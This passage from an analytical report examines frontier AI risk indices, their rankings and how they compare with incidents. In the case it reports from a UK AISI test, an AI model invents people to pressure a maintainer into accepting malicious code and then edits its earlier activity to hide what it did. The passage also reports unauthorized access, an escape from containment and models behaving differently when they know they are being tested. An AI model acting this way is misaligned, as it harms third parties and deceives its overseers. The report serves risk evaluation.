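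Hard steps within a task can also change how models rank. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found using RepliBench, its self-replication test, that the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto that computing power and keep their access to it. Suppose a model's success rates on four such steps are 90%, 90%, 30% and 20%. Its average is 57.5%, but if it has to complete all four and the steps are independent, its chance of success is about 5%. A model that scores 50% on every step has a lower average but a slightly better chance, about 6%.

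Scores for cyber offense are also harder to interpret because defenders use the same models. A model that finds security flaws quickly can help a company fix them before anyone attacks, but an index counts that skill only as a danger. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who gets access first and how fast companies install patches.

Assessors with inside access, such as METR, also weigh unreleased models and companies' internal monitoring, which the makers of public indices can't see. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

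### The case of Claude Mythos 5

Concordia AI's launch findings, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, listed the Claude family under "stable low risk" for all four domains in 2025 Q3. Ten months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network, with seven models. In one run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

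The runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The test conditions were unusually permissive. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. That doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

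The 21% therefore doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary use. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

Few people could have used the model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a defensive security program called Project Glasswing. This may also explain why the model is missing from the headlines of Concordia AI's 2026 updates, since a platform that tests models through ordinary public access may never have been able to score it. However, Mythos 5 lacks the safety filters built into its generally available counterpart, Claude Fable 5, so in that respect the tested model was closer to what invited customers get than to what the public gets.

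The incident doesn't show that the 2025 rating was wrong when Concordia AI published it, since the rating covered earlier, less capable models with their safeguards in place. But it shows why a model family's rating shouldn't carry over to the family's next model. A low index for a very capable model also depends heavily on its safeguards staying on. With the product formula, a model that scores 90 for capability and 95 for safety has an index of 4.5. If switching off its filters lowers the safety score to 60, the index rises to 36.

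The incident also exposed a gap in what the early index measured. No attacker was involved, so refusals and resistance to jailbreaks were not relevant. The loss-of-control findings at launch relied on MASK, an honesty test that doesn't show whether an agent stuck on a hard task will target strangers. A developer can do well on misuse while its agents still need close supervision. On 29 July, the day after the institute discovered the incident, FAR.AI reported that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against misuse had held in its own tests.

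Mythos 5 may have thought that the people were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently.

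Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This rule makes sense for an index because an agent that too readily decides that nothing is real could make the same mistake in actual use. But the rule is in tension with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models can behave worse in evaluations than in use. A publisher could report both the rate of bad behavior and how often the model cited a simulation as its reason, and let readers decide how to weigh them.

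Newer models behaved better when the testers tried them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models were more aware of being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it knew about the benchmark, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, though cheating on a task is different from attacking a stranger. Until someone separates the two explanations, a newer model's lower score on a test like this is weak evidence that it is safer.

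### Whether publishers rank models alike

If two publishers with different methods produce similar rankings, the result probably doesn't depend on one publisher's peculiar choices. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index from May 2026 and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) have eight developers in common. The comparison is loose, since one ranks models and the other companies:

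| Developer | Company grade | Model's Risk Index | Risk Index without the test Qwen lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| xAI | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Mistral | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Six of the eight developers have the same rank in the first two columns. The rank correlation is 0.79 (1 − 6 × 18/(8 × 63), where 18 is the sum of the squared differences in rank). Leaving out the one test on which Qwen has no result lowers it to 0.60, which could easily arise by chance with only eight developers. The institute's experts saw the Center for AI Safety's results before grading, so the two rankings are not fully independent.

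The publishers agree most about Claude and GPT models, which did well in both Concordia AI's and the Center for AI Safety's indices. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gray Swan's later results, OpenAI's newest models also resisted jailbreaks better than Google's.

Assessments of xAI conflict. Grok 4.3 had the third-best Risk Index of the eight models, partly because it refused hazardous virology questions and scored low for needless harm in games. But Concordia AI had singled out the Grok family for its rise in loss-of-control risk, FAR.AI broke the next version cheaply, and the company's overall grade was an F. Where a model like this ranks depends mostly on which dangers the publisher chose to test.

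Agreement between the rankings also can't show that they track real risk. Publishers that use the same tests will share those tests' errors, as with MASK, and even different tests could all miss how an agent behaves when it gets stuck. The developer of Mythos 5 is at the top of both rankings.

### Comparing scores with incidents

The most convincing check would be to see whether models with higher indices go on to cause more harm. No publisher or outside researcher appears to have done this for a risk index of frontier models.

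Checking the indices against a count of 2026 incidents would be misleading, because it would suggest that a low risk index predicts incidents. Besides the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times when Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Two of these three developers make the model families that Concordia AI had rated lowest for risk.

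The count depends on which companies looked for incidents and published what they found. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It later widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. A company that doesn't search its records would report no incidents, however its models behaved. The companies that reported incidents also run many demanding cyber tests with safeguards off, which gives their models more chances to do damage.

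The incidents don't have a common cause either. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet, while the UK AI Security Institute had done so on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. An incident count therefore measures the testers' security as well as the models' conduct.

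A fair study would fix the index scores before the incidents happen, record how much people use each model and for what, and include companies that are required to report incidents. It would also need many incidents. Suppose a group of high-index models causes an average of four serious incidents a year, and an equally used group of low-index models causes an average of two. By chance, the low-index group would still have at least as many incidents as the high-index group in about 27% of years. Several years of data might be enough to show the difference, but by then publishers would have replaced most of the tests, and developers would have replaced most of the models.

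Researchers could test the indices against frequent, minor harms sooner than against rare catastrophes. They could compare cyber indices with the models that investigators identify in fraud or hacking cases, or loss-of-control indices with companies' records of agents that deleted files or made false reports. Even a good match wouldn't prove that an index also predicts rare catastrophes.

### Uses the evidence supports

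The evidence supports comparing models within one domain and one edition of an index when the gap between them is large. If one model refuses nearly all hazardous biology requests and another answers nearly all of them, a company can use that difference to choose between them without knowing how many attackers there are. A gap of a few points doesn't justify the same confidence, because the scores contain measurement error, the weights are disputable, and the effects of evaluation awareness are unknown.

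An index is also useful for choosing which models to study closely. Suppose an evaluator has time for detailed tests of only 8 out of 40 models, and 4 of the 40 are dangerous. If the index ranks 3 of those 4 in its top 8, testing the top 8 will find 3 dangerous models, whereas testing 8 at random would find fewer than one on average. The index can be very useful even if it is wrong about most of the models it flags, because the detailed tests correct those errors. But they would miss the fourth dangerous model, so an evaluator should also examine some low-scoring models, especially highly capable ones that score low because of their safeguards.

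A low index isn't a sound basis for giving an agent broad permissions or leaving it unsupervised, because the tests are run under particular conditions and the person deploying the agent may change all of them.

None of these scores can measure expected harm. If two experts agree on a model's index, but one expects 10 serious attackers a year to use it and a success to cost $1 million, while the other expects 1,000 attackers and a cost of $1 billion, their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of 100,000. A better benchmark would not settle that disagreement, which an official needs to resolve to decide whether a new safety rule is worth its cost.

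Forecasts at least estimate risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which leading AI models estimate the probability of catastrophic events. It also cites human experts, who put the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These estimates may be badly wrong, and for events this rare it will take a long time to find out. But unlike an index score of 40, a probability can be used directly to calculate expected harm.

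Risk modeling could connect the scores to real risk by breaking an attack into steps and estimating the chance of each with and without an AI model's help. Benchmark results would inform some of those estimates, alongside uplift studies and records of past attacks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions and held a workshop with 22 experts to work out what rigorous risk models should look like. They produced an agenda of open questions, so publishers don't yet have a settled method for turning their scores into probabilities.
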